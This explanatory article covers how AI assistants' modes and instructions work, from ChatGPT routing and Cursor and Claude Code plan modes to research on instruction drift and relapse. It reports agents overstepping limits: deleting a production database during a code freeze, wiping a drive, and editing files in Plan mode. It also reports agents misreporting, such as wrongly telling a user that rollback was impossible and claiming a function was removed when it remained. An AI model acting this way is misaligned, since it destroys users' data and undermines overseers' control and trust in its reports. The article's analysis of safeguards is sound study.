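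The five questions the router misses cause the trouble. "How long do I have to object to a rent increase?" is short and sounds simple, but the answer may depend on the city and the type of lease. If the router sends it to the fast model, the tenant gets a fluent answer and has no reason to ask again. The company has an incentive to treat doubtful cases as easy ones because it pays for the extra computing.

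A visible choice makes the product more predictable. The tenant who selects High knows what to expect and can use the length of the wait as a rough check. The mistaken cut to Extended shows the limits of that check, but the launch-day fault was even harder to diagnose because users had not known how much thinking to expect.

A product can combine the two by letting the router choose by default and marking each answer with the model and level of thought that produced it. The tenant would then see that the thirty-day figure came from the fast model and could ask for a second attempt with more reasoning, an option ChatGPT has offered in a menu under the answer. Since June 2026, subscribers have also been able to hold down the send button on their phones to choose a model for one message without changing their default. Like the pedal in the vi experiment, this leaves no mode that the user could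 forget to turn off, but it doesn't require continuous pressure.

Merging Chat and Work makes a wrong guess more harmful. The tenant can ask again if ChatGPT answers a question about the lease with too little reasoning, but can't undo it if ChatGPT sends a letter to the landlord that the tenant only wanted drafted. OpenAI says that Work asks for approval before important actions, so the tenant should still get to decide whether to send the letter.

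## Coding assistants that can ask, plan or act

Programmers could choose whether an assistant talked or acted before ChatGPT users could. A coding assistant works on a codebase, the files that make up a program, and in some modes it can change those files and run commands. If a developer asks, "Why does the login page time out?", the assistant explains the likely cause in one mode, but in another it may rewrite the login code before the developer has read any explanation.

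A coding assistant can do harm directly, and sometimes nobody can undo it, whereas a false belief about a chatbot's style does no harm until the user acts on an answer, as the tenant did by putting off the letter. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. In one, Google's Antigravity was clearing a single project's temporary files when it deleted an entire section of the user's drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In another, an agent in the code editor Cursor took about nine seconds to delete a company's production database, which its customers depended on, along with the backups.

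### The modes in Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor's *Agent mode* lists four modes. Developers switch between them with a menu or by pressing Shift+Tab.

| Mode | Intended use | Can it edit files? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Building features and fixing bugs | Yes |
| Ask | Understanding code | No |
| Plan | Large changes the developer wants to review first | Yes, after the developer approves the plan |
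| Debug | Bugs that need evidence from the running program | Yes |

Ask has the simplest rule, because it never allows edits. In Plan, according to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the assistant asks questions, studies the code and writes a plan, which the developer can revise and then click to build. Edits therefore become allowed partway through the conversation, and either the software or the model has to detect the change.

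Claude Code instead has permission modes, which determine what the assistant may do without asking. In manual mode, it asks for approval before most edits and commands, while in "accept edits" mode it can change files without approval. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Plan mode is for research and proposals, and bypass permissions mode removes nearly all checks. A status bar shows which mode is on.

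Users can still make mistakes with the controls even when that label is in view. In settings files, the value for Manual mode is "default", although terminal sessions now normally start in auto mode. Shift+Tab usually switches to the next mode, but when Claude has presented a plan and is waiting for a decision, it approves the plan and editing begins. Anthropic tells users to press Esc first. Plan mode is on in both situations, so a developer who knows the mode can still press the wrong key.

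The order of the modes adds to the risk. Auto mode follows plan mode if the session offers it. If the developer has also made bypass permissions available, that mode comes between the two, so a single keypress switches from planning to almost no checks.

### What happens on a switch

When a developer selects Plan, the menu or status bar changes first. The product then informs the model by adding text to the conversation. One Cursor user's report, *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, reproduces one such message from December 2025. The message prohibited edits and the use of any tool that does more than read "until explicitly instructed". It also instructed the model to start work if it determined that the user wanted the plan carried out.

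In the third step, the product can remove the editing tool from the model's input, refuse calls to it, or leave it available and rely on the text to keep the model from using it. Windsurf, another coding product, gives its Ask mode only search tools but has "all tools enabled" in Plan mode, according to its *Cascade Modes*.

The menu, the text and the tools can fall out of step, with different results.

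| Menu | Text sent to the model | Editing tools | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Ask | Withheld | Answers without edits |
| Plan | Plan | Available | A plan, if the model obeys |
| Plan | Agent | Available | Edits while the menu shows Plan |
| Agent | Plan | Available | No edits, even after approval |
| Ask | Agent | Withheld | Failed attempts to edit |

Users can't tell from a mode's name which of these parts it controls. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Ronacher (2025) writes that he expected plan mode to make the tools read-only. He found that the editing tools were still there and that Claude apparently used one of them to write the plan. As far as he could tell, only a short prompt and recurring reminders kept Claude from making other edits.

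By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a stronger rule, under which edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan. But the rule has an exception for terminal sessions in which bypass permissions is available, even if the developer hasn't turned it on. In those sessions, plan mode is again largely a requested setting. Two developers could therefore both select plan mode but have different protection, because one of them started the program with an option that made bypass permissions available.

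### Edits while Ask or Plan was selected

Reports on Cursor's public forum describe failures in both directions. Each is one person's account, often with a reply from Cursor staff. The reports show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because people rarely post about sessions where Plan mode worked.

A developer using a late February 2026 version of Cursor reported in *Switch Mode is Ignored, Cursor Reverts to Agent Behavior* that the selected mode applied only to the first message. On later messages, the assistant edited files even though Ask or Plan was still selected. Cursor staff called this a known issue and said the mode could "reset", especially with the company's own Composer models. They suggested trying a model that "follows mode boundaries better". This advice implies that software was not reliably blocking the edits, since changing the model would otherwise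 have made no difference.

In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, from the same month, a developer asked Composer to revise a plan, and it revised the code instead. Staff recommended starting a new chat and using explicit wording such as "update the plan to include X". The developer tried both, but the edits continued. Staff then acknowledged that Plan mode did not reliably stay read-only, "especially in longer conversations".

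Pineiro reported the problem in March in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, and the company later replied that it had fixed it. In April, *Composer 2 making changes in Plan mode* described the same behavior with a newer model, reported by another developer using a test version. This time staff suggested adding a rule to the project's instructions telling the model never to edit files in Plan mode, a second text instruction for a model that had already disregarded one. Staff said the rule was "Not perfect" but noticeably reduced the problem.

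In the December 2025 report that reproduced the reminder, the assistant tried to install software packages while Plan was selected, and the developer canceled the command. The assistant then tried to delete lines from a file in use, but the command failed because the computer required an administrator's password. That requirement was an enforced limit unrelated to Plan mode, and it worked because it did not rely on the model to follow instructions.

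The developer had the model write much of that report, including an explanation that it had become "solution-focused". This explanation is weak evidence, since a model can plausibly explain its behavior without access to what caused it. *ContextCov* (2026), which turns written project rules into automatic checks, distinguishes two ways agents break such rules. Either the model fails to take the rule into account, or it prioritizes finishing the task or following patterns in the surrounding code. The forum report fits both. The developer later reported a full week of heavy use without a recurrence.

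### A model still planning after the switch to Agent

The opposite failure occurs when the assistant won't edit files after the user has switched to a mode that allows it. *AI does not recognize mode switch*, from March 2026, describes a developer who finished a plan in Cursor and selected Agent, but the assistant kept replying that it was in Plan mode. Restarting Cursor didn't help. Staff explained that the menu had switched, but the model was still receiving the previous mode's instructions.

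The developer got around it by switching to Ask, asking the assistant whether it was in Ask mode, switching to Agent, and asking again. The assistant carried out the plan only after this. In reply to a similar report, *Switching Between Modes*, staff suggested typing "You are in Agent mode. Edit the files directly." They said this usually worked, which implies that the editing tools were available all along and only the text was out of date.

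The model was following instructions that the software was still sending, although to the developer this looks like a relapse. Conductor was affected as well as Cursor. Its *Improved Plan Mode* (2025) announced a fix for Claude acting as if it were still in plan mode after leaving it.

Cursor's help page now says that switching modes "starts a fresh context window". This should prevent earlier instructions from carrying over into the new mode, but it could also discard discussion that the user still needs. The developer who reported the problem in *Switching Between Modes*, for example, used Ask to build up an understanding of the code and then wanted Agent to act on it.

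Either kind of mismatch is less dangerous when the mode withholds the tools for editing files. In *Auto model misidentifies Ask vs Agent mode and attempts write actions*, a user selected Ask, but the model replied that it was in Agent mode and tried to create and change files. Ask had no functions for doing so, so the files were safe, though the user lost time and paid for the failed attempts. For this reason, staff had recommended Ask in December 2025 to a developer who wanted to look at files without risking changes. The February report of edits in Ask suggests that this protection may not have worked in every version.

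### Who may end the planning?

Some edits during planning happen because the product has left Plan mode. The December report describes the orange Plan button turning into a gray Agent button "with no input from me at all". *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, another user's report, describes destructive commands. Staff asked that user to confirm that the Plan indicator had been on, so they could tell whether the mode had switched unexpectedly or the model had broken the rules of the selected mode. A more prominent indicator would help only with unwanted switches.

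Cursor also allows some mode switches by design. Since version 2.4, the assistant has been able to ask to change modes, and staff explained in *Plan mode default not working* that the "Auto-Approved Mode Transitions" setting lets it switch without explicit approval. A developer who turned this on could be surprised weeks later when a remark about the plan leads to a switch. The title of one report, *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*, describes such a misunderstanding. Staff responded by asking how the user had configured the auto-approval setting.

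Refusing a switch did not always prevent confusion about the mode. In *I can't believe this bug is back again*, from spring 2026, a user described the model receiving a message that the user had rejected the mode switch, then another that it was now in Agent mode. Staff identified a race, a fault in which two parts of a program update in an unpredictable order.

Other users want switching modes to be easier. By early April, one user was complaining in *Cursor cant jump automatically to build mode anymore* (2026) that there now seemed to be "a hard block" on leaving Plan. The user thought Cursor should recognize a request for action and switch by itself. The coding agent Devin has a documented feature that switches from Plan to Code when the agent detects that the user is ready.

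As with ChatGPT's plan to merge Chat and Work, a wrong guess about the mode matters most when nobody can undo the result. A product could switch modes automatically for edits it can fully undo and require approval for anything else.

### The Replit database

The best-known case of an agent acting when it should have held back involved no mode menu. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change a program, but the agent ran destructive commands and deleted his production database. It later reported that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

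Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin he could not restore the data with the rollback function, but he recovered it himself. According to The Stack, Lemkin asked publicly how anyone could use such a tool for live systems "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

Lemkin set the freeze by asking for it in the same conversation as his other instructions. He repeated the request several times, but the agent could still alter the live database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others".

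Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating development databases, which programmers use for testing, from production ones. He said the company was also improving its backups and working on a "planning/chat-only mode", in which users could discuss a project without risking their codebase, as Tom's Hardware reported.

These safeguards work differently. If the agent can reach only the development database, it can't delete the production one, even if it misreads or disregards every instruction. A planning mode protects code in a similar way only if the software prevents the agent from editing it. If the mode merely adds a sentence telling the agent to plan, it offers no more protection than Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code.

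Replit's documentation from November 2026 describes planning "without a separate mode". Users can ask for a plan, and the agent often proposes one itself, but those who want only a plan should say so explicitly. Users don't have to choose a mode or risk being misled by its label, but they again have to type a request to stop the agent from building too early. Replit still keeps development and production databases separate and lets users restore a project to an earlier checkpoint, so a premature edit should be easier to repair than it was for Lemkin.

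### Limits of withholding tools

An assistant whose editing tool is blocked can still change files by running shell commands, so Claude Code handles commands separately during planning. In sessions where auto mode is available, the classifier normally reviews them. Otherwise, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. Software prevents rejected commands from running, but the classifier is another model and may approve a command it should have rejected.

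Rules about files are also coarse. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents that exceed their instructions, compared its own method with policies that limit which files an agent may create, delete or change. Such a policy can restrict an agent to one file, but it can't stop all unwanted changes inside that file, such as rewriting a part the user wanted to preserve. This hardly matters in Ask mode, where the agent shouldn't edit anything. But once the developer has approved a plan, the software may let the agent edit the login file without being able to tell whether an edit belongs to the plan.

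Text instructions remain useful for that finer judgment. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study of written limits for agents, suggests that guidance may be enough to improve an agent's work, but that preventing undesirable changes may require enforcement. So a developer could ask the agent to keep a change small while the software blocks its access to the customer database.

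### What the studies count

Wang, Zhu and colleagues offer the broadest count of related failures. They classified 81 of their 695 incidents as cases in which users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent, and in 36 of those the agent was working with high autonomy. They classified 261 as cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked. The categories overlap and include chatbots and voice assistants as well as coding tools. The incidents come from public databases of failures, so the researchers warn that the counts don't show how common each problem is in use.

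The counts also don't distinguish between a developer who selected the wrong mode and one whose assistant broke the rules of the right mode. None of these studies tested whether developers know which mode is active. Researchers could test this much as Sarter and Woods did with pilots, by interrupting a coding session, covering the screen, and asking the developer which mode is on and whether the next message could change a file. They could include sessions in which the assistant had just changed modes by itself, to see whether developers notice.

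Companies could use their own records to measure how often an assistant acts outside its selected mode. Cursor, for example, could calculate the share of Plan mode conversations in which the assistant changed a source file before the developer clicked to build the plan. Breaking that share down by model and conversation length would also test the remark by Cursor staff, made in forum replies without figures, that Plan mode is less reliable in long conversations.

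## Instructions that fade during long conversations

Researchers have measured how well models follow instructions over long conversations. They tested simpler rules than Cursor's Plan mode, such as answering only in French or in exactly three bullet points. Their results matter most for modes that users set by typing.

Suppose the tenant's assistant has no accuracy style, so the tenant types, "Use only verified facts from now on," and the assistant agrees. This sets a mode, but no menu or label shows it. Claude Code sends a selected style with every request, whereas a typed rule is one line in an old message. As the conversation grows, the model may stop following the rule, or the product may drop it to make room for newer text.

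An assistant can stop following a typed instruction by its second reply. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for every reply to begin with the letter o and stay under 200 words. The first answer begins "ok, I'm an artificial intelligence", but the second, to a question about sports, begins with "Sports".

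### Eight rounds between two chatbots

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this weakness instruction drift and built a test for it. They gave two copies of the same model separate system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require answers in French and the other a joyful tone.

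The researchers then went back to each round and replaced the message to one copy with a fixed question, such as what it would do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the new answer, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts for which a program could check the answers this way, so they needed no human or AI judge.

In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. The model still drifted from its prompt when the other copy had none, so conflicting instructions can't be the whole cause.

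### Why a rule loses influence

Li and colleagues suspected that instructions fade because of a part of the network called attention. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines information from all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. Components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight, and the weights in each head add up to 1. A token with a larger weight contributes more to the result.

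Because the total is fixed, new text leaves less weight for old text. If a rule has *n* tokens, each weighted *w* times as heavily as an ordinary token, and the rest of the conversation has *N* tokens, the rule's share of the weight is

nw / (nw + N).

If a rule is ten tokens long and each of its tokens gets ten times the ordinary attention weight, the rule receives 20 percent of the total attention when the conversation has 400 other tokens and 2.4 percent when it has 4,000. The full rule is still in the conversation, but it contributes much less to each new word.

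The measured pattern was less smooth than this formula suggests. Li and colleagues found that the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. They suggest this happens because a model's own words resemble the text it already has, while a user's message introduces something new. They acknowledge having shown only that attention and obedience decline together. The attention figures they plot come from a single head in a smaller model than the one in the main drift test.

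A remedy called split-softmax directly increases the system prompt's share of the model's attention. The software raises that share to the power of *k*, a number between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to match. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Smaller values of *k* improved obedience but reduced scores on a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in test scores, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt during the conversation, although repetition worked better in the later rounds. Unlike repetition, which any user can do, split-softmax is available only to someone who runs the model.

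*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a prompt's influence shrinks. Xiang gave models pairs of prompts that differed by as little as one word, followed both with the same human-written text, and compared the models' internal numbers as they read it, so any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as *t* to the power of −0.55 to −0.7, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. Each time *t* grew tenfold, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the difference remained.

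Artificially increasing the weight on the prompt stopped or reversed this decay, which supports the attention explanation. But Xiang warns against judging influence from attention weights alone, because trained models often put a large weight on the first token even though it carries little information about the prompt. The experiments used small models, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial assistants.

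Xiang suggests that a prompt's lasting effect may come from the replies it has already shaped. For instance, several replies in French make another French reply likely, even if the original instruction has little direct effect. Earlier replies would reinforce an accuracy rule less, because "thirty days" looks the same in the conversation whether or not the assistant checked it.

### Fifty turns with rules from real users

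In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. They collected 1,446 rules that people had given chatbots, such as "All responses must be snarky", and inserted them into 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns. Another model judged whether each answer followed every rule then in force. In a separate check, this judge was right about 94 percent of the time.

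| How the user gave the rules | Average drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50, 11 models | Drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

Adding rules as the conversation goes on is a natural way to use a chatbot. The tenant might ask for verified facts, then for shorter answers, then for plain English. In this test, adding rules this way produced the largest decline.

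Truncation may be a simpler explanation than attention for some of the decline. When a conversation became too long for a model's context window, the software kept only the most recent part, so a rule from the first message could be lost. But truncation can't explain the results for the random mixture, where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

Replacing a rule with a new one brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation. A new instruction late in a long chat therefore works well at first, but may not last as long as one given at the start.

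Canaverde and colleagues chose rules that several AI judges could score consistently and left out rules about an answer's content, so a rule such as "Use only verified facts" would probably not have qualified. The results show that models stop following rules about form and style, but they are only indirect evidence about rules on accuracy.

### Which current models drift?

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found large differences among seven more capable models. Each conversation began with one lasting rule, which could be a word count, a format, a persona, a fact to remember or a condition such as never recommending a product above $50. Later messages stayed on a related topic without repeating the rule, and some made it harder to follow. For example, after a rule requiring exactly three bullet points, the user might ask for the pros and cons of several approaches.

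The researchers tested each model 125 times, at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. An answer counted as a success only if it followed the rule and dealt with the user's request. After each failure, they used a copy of the conversation to ask the model to list its active instructions. They also tested whether restating the rule got the model to follow it again.

| Model | Successful answers | Failures | Failures where the model could state the rule | Failures fully corrected by restating it |
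|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 47 | 43 | 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. The average success rate across all seven models was 90.9 percent on turn 3 and 90.0 percent on turn 12, so most of these failures can't be the result of a rule gradually fading over the first dozen turns. Some models broke certain rules early, while others almost never broke them.

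The decline was clearer in a smaller test of three models in longer conversations. Between turns 12 and 50, the success rate fell from 96 to 82.5 percent for GPT-5.4, from 54 to 32.5 percent for Gemini, and from 100 to 95 percent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

Some failures in long conversations have causes other than drift. In a further test without Gemini, models at turn 50 could always state their numerical rules but followed them only 79 percent of the time. All five failures involved counting something in the answer itself, such as its words, so the models may have been trying to follow the rules but miscounted.

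The scoring also understates how often models follow the rules. In a check of ten answers from GPT-5.4, all ten followed the rule, but two counted as failures because they didn't handle the request properly. The paper's averages for each kind of rule differ between its text and its tables, although both show conditional rules as the hardest and remembered facts as the easiest.

### Does drift level off?

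In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift usually settles at a steady level instead of growing without limit. In one test, open models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points for eight turns, while the user kept asking for something more conversational or personal. The researchers compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model.

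They describe the gap between the two, *D*, with the equation

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

Here *g* is a systematic change that depends on the current gap, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of any reminder. If *g* tends to shrink large gaps and widen small ones, *D* will settle around a fixed level. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line, *a* + *bD*, to the change in *D* from one turn to the next. The line crosses zero at *D* = −*a*/*b*, where the gap should on average stay the same.

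Reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but for the larger Llama-3.1-70B it rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. In a second test, where the models played customers of a shop or airline, reminders reduced the average gap by 6 to 12 percent for all three models.

The fitted line is weak evidence that something pulls the gap back to a steady level. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, *b* was about −1.05, which means the next gap hardly depended on the current one. Random variation around a constant average would give nearly the same result. Either way, the gap was not building up, though the test lasted only eight turns.

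A model could also keep a steady gap while breaking the rule in every third answer, because the gap measures distance from GPT-4.1, not how often the model follows the rule. In the longer tests by Canaverde and colleagues and by Zhu and Yuan, performance was lower at turn 50 than earlier in the conversation. Dongre and colleagues make a good case against assuming that every conversation gets steadily worse, but they don't show that long ones are safe.

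### What 97 percent adherence means over twenty turns

Even a rule that never fades can fail often over a whole conversation. Suppose the assistant follows the tenant's rule in 97 percent of its answers, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that it follows the rule in all twenty answers is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

Nearly half of such conversations would contain at least one answer that breaks the rule. To avoid this in 95 percent of them, the assistant would need to follow the rule in about 99.7 percent of its answers.

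The result changes if adherence falls as the conversation continues, or if failures occur together.

| Pattern over twenty answers | Conversations with no failure | Average number of failures in the other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 97% adherence throughout, failures independent | 54% | 1.3 |
| Starts at 97% and falls by half a point each turn | 20% | 1.9 |
| Falls in the same way but levels off at 95% | 38% | 1.5 |
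| Averages 97%, but once the rule fails it never returns | 94% | About 11 |

Leveling off almost doubles the share of conversations with no failure, but that share is still below the 54 percent in the first row because the assistant settles at a lower rate of adherence.

The first and last rows have the same total number of failures, about 60 per hundred conversations. When failures are independent, they are spread across many conversations, so a tenant has a fair chance of getting a bad answer but can usually trust the next one. When a lapse is permanent, most tenants never get a bad answer, but those who do get about eleven in a row. They also have more chances to notice the problem, if the failures are visible.

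Real conversations probably fall somewhere between these two patterns. Hong and colleagues describe how earlier errors can interfere with later replies, which would make failures cluster. Failures also cluster by model, as Gemini's results show. An average of 97 percent across several assistants could mean that one fails often and the others rarely do. Measuring this clustering requires counting how many conversations have no failures and how often an assistant follows a rule again after breaking it.

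### When and how to remind an assistant

The obvious remedy is to repeat the instruction. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly a model follows instructions, tested this over ten turns. The researchers told a model to work a concept into its answers, such as characters from superhero stories, and scored the result from 0 to 2. When they gave the instruction only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 on the first turn to 0.64 on the second and 0.20 on the tenth, which was almost the same as with no instruction. When they repeated the instruction in every message, the score on the tenth turn was 1.27.

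The sudden drop on the second turn looks more like a mistake about how long the instruction should last than like gradual fading. A model may apply an instruction only to the request it came with. The tenant's words "from now on" should reduce this risk. The test appears to have used Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, so current assistants may do much better.

A reminder is less reliable after the assistant has broken a rule. In Zhu and Yuan's test, restating the rule fully corrected 49 of the 79 failures, partly corrected 18, and did not improve the other 12.

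*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different times and ways of reminding a model of its persona. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's recent messages on a standard scale of ADHD symptoms, from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the models had largely stopped portraying the student's ADHD.

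The researchers tried a general reminder to stay in character, a full repetition of the persona, and a specific correction. For the correction, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences about which behaviors to show more or less. Some reminders came at fixed points, and others only after the score had changed by a set amount.

| Type of reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of drift |
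|---|---|---|
| General reminder | Fixed | 22% |
| General reminder | After detected drift | 27% |
| Full persona repeated | Fixed | 35% |
| Full persona repeated | After detected drift | 38% |
| Specific correction | After detected drift | 87% |

Sending reminders only after signs of drift had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The software detects drift only after the behavior has changed. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing, though the 87 percent figure may overstate how well the specific correction worked. The correction's writer saw the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so the correction could target exactly what the judges would score.

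Each reminder applied only to the next reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, the symptom score changed by less than one point on average over intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one. The intervals without a reminder include the rapid decline at the start of each conversation, which exaggerates the difference.

Leins and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues, which found that models of several designs followed instructions less as conversations got longer. That study tested repeating instructions, teaching the model, summarizing the conversation and changing the attention mechanism, and reported improvements of up to 79 percent.

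For the tenant's rule, a fixed schedule is also easier to build, because software can attach the same sentence to every message without detecting lapses. Zhu and Yuan found that adding the active rule before each reply restored an average of 62 percent of the lost compliance, while giving the model about 13 percent more text to process.

The software must first recognize which messages contain lasting rules. Hong and colleagues built a system that saves these rules separately from the rest of the conversation and includes them every time. Without this store, the system selected old messages by their similarity to the current question, and its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A rule about beginning with the letter o, for example, has little in common with a question about sports. For the same reason, a search for earlier messages about deposits could easily miss "Use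 only verified facts from now on".

### Why asking the assistant proves little

The tenant might try to check the mode by asking, "Are you still using only verified facts?" An assistant can answer yes, and even repeat the rule word for word, while breaking it in its other answers. In Zhu and Yuan's main test, models correctly stated the rule in 70 of the 79 cases where they had failed.

Stating a rule is easier than following it. When a user asks what the rule is, the question directs the model to it, and the model only has to find and repeat one sentence. When the tenant asks about a rent increase, the question doesn't mention verification, but the rule still has to affect every claim in the answer.

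The test results also show how little the tenant learns when the assistant states the rule correctly. Of the 875 answers, 796 succeeded, or 91.0 percent. The models stated the rule correctly in 866 cases. Even if those cases included all 796 successes, the success rate among them would be 91.9 percent, so a correct statement of the rule would raise the tenant's confidence by less than one percentage point.

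An assistant that can't state its rule may still be following it. In a small additional test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in six of ten answers but stated it correctly in only one of ten cases. In one example, it ended its answer with the required word count in brackets but refused to say what its instructions were.

A product could include the selected mode in the model's input so that the assistant could name it correctly. But like an on-screen label, the name would show only which mode the user had selected.

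Adding a second rule that the tenant can see, such as ending every answer with the word "checked", and treating its disappearance as a warning also seems unreliable. Zhu and Yuan gave models two rules at once in a test of 34 answers. Gemini often broke both rules together. The other six models broke a rule in three answers but kept the other rule each time, so "checked" could keep appearing after the model had stopped checking.

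The tenant would do better to ask which law gives them thirty days than to ask about the mode. The assistant might still cite the wrong law or invent one, but the tenant can look up the citation.

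## Settings that persist after being switched off

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake, called relapse, and keep following a rule the user has withdrawn. Suppose the tenant types, "Forget the rule about verified facts. Just help me brainstorm arguments against the increase." If the assistant still offers only what it can verify, the tenant gets two cautious arguments and may conclude that the case is weak.

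Relapse is easy to miss in tests as well as in use. For example, when a user replaced one rule with another, Canaverde and colleagues scored each answer only against the current rules. An answer that followed the new rule but also kept following the old one could have received full marks.

### A function that keeps coming back

*Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to define an extra function called audit_log in every program. The assistant does this for a few tasks, and then the user withdraws the request. Several turns later the assistant is still adding audit_log, occasionally next to a comment in which it claims to have removed the function.

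Zhu's experiment was simpler than this example. It used 67 short programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard test of Python coding. A scripted user set a task and then asked for two, five or eight extra functions, which could be empty. The user later canceled the second of these requests by name and asked for lean code. The cancellation came immediately in some scripts and after unrelated requests in others, such as noting the program's running time in its documentation. The model then wrote one program, and software checked whether it contained the canceled function. Mentioning the function only in a comment did not count as relapse.

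The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, included the canceled function.

| Extra functions requested | Canceled straight away | Canceled after unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 attempts respectively. When there are no failures in *n* attempts, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is about 0.5 percent for each model.

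The small model may have relapsed more with eight requests because it had more instructions to keep track of. *LIFT* (2026), a test of rules that apply to particular sections of a document, gives some support for this. Rules elsewhere in the document made GPT-5 nano worse at following the rules for a given section but had little effect on frontier models.

But Zhu's requests were also nearly identical. When there were eight requests, the program still needed seven similar functions after the cancellation, and a model writing them one after another might simply continue the series. Repeating the experiment with eight different kinds of request would help separate these explanations.

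The scripts also contained no earlier replies from the model, so it had never written the canceled function before. In a real chat, its earlier programs would contain the function, which might make the model more likely to write it again. Zhu's rates could therefore be too low for ordinary use, even though the test was artificial in other ways.

In a separate analysis, Zhu found that the relapse rate was 23 percent at the moment of cancellation and showed no clear change over the next several turns. These results give users no reason to wait for a canceled rule to fade, even if they have seen active rules weaken with time.

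Users also cannot rely on the model's statements about what it has removed. One program defined the canceled function next to a comment saying that the model had removed it "as per the latest instruction". A human rater checked 182 programs without seeing the software's results, and the rater's judgments initially differed from those results on four programs. The rater was wrong in all four cases, having overlooked a function that came with a comment saying it had been removed.

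### Sending only the rules in force

Zhu's fix, ReBIND, keeps a separate record of the user's rules and marks a rule as withdrawn when the user cancels it. Before the model writes the program, the software writes a new specification with the task and the rules still in force, and sends the model this instead of the conversation. If the user asked for five extra functions and canceled one called sanitize_args, the specification lists the other four and doesn't mention sanitize_args, so the model has no canceled instruction to follow.

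Qwen3-8B did not relapse in any of the 2,968 readable programs it wrote this way. However, 7 to 11 percent of its attempts were in a format the software could not read, and Zhu excluded these from the count. In a later comparison, the programs' overall scores fell by 3.4 percentage points. Even when Zhu counted every unreadable program in that comparison as a relapse, the repair reduced the relapse rate. The repair used about 1.5 times as many tokens per completed task.

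Checking the program afterwards gave most of the same benefit. The relapse rate was 25 percent when the checker had no information about which rules the user had canceled. It fell to 2.5 percent when the checker had that information and could send the program back with a list of violations.

Both methods suit code better than the tenant's chat. Zhu's rules came from scripts, and a program checked each one. A product would have to detect that "just help me brainstorm" cancels a rule about verified facts, and it couldn't check automatically whether the assistant was still following that rule. Replacing the conversation with a short specification could also discard what the tenant had said about the lease.

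### Stating the rules without obeying them

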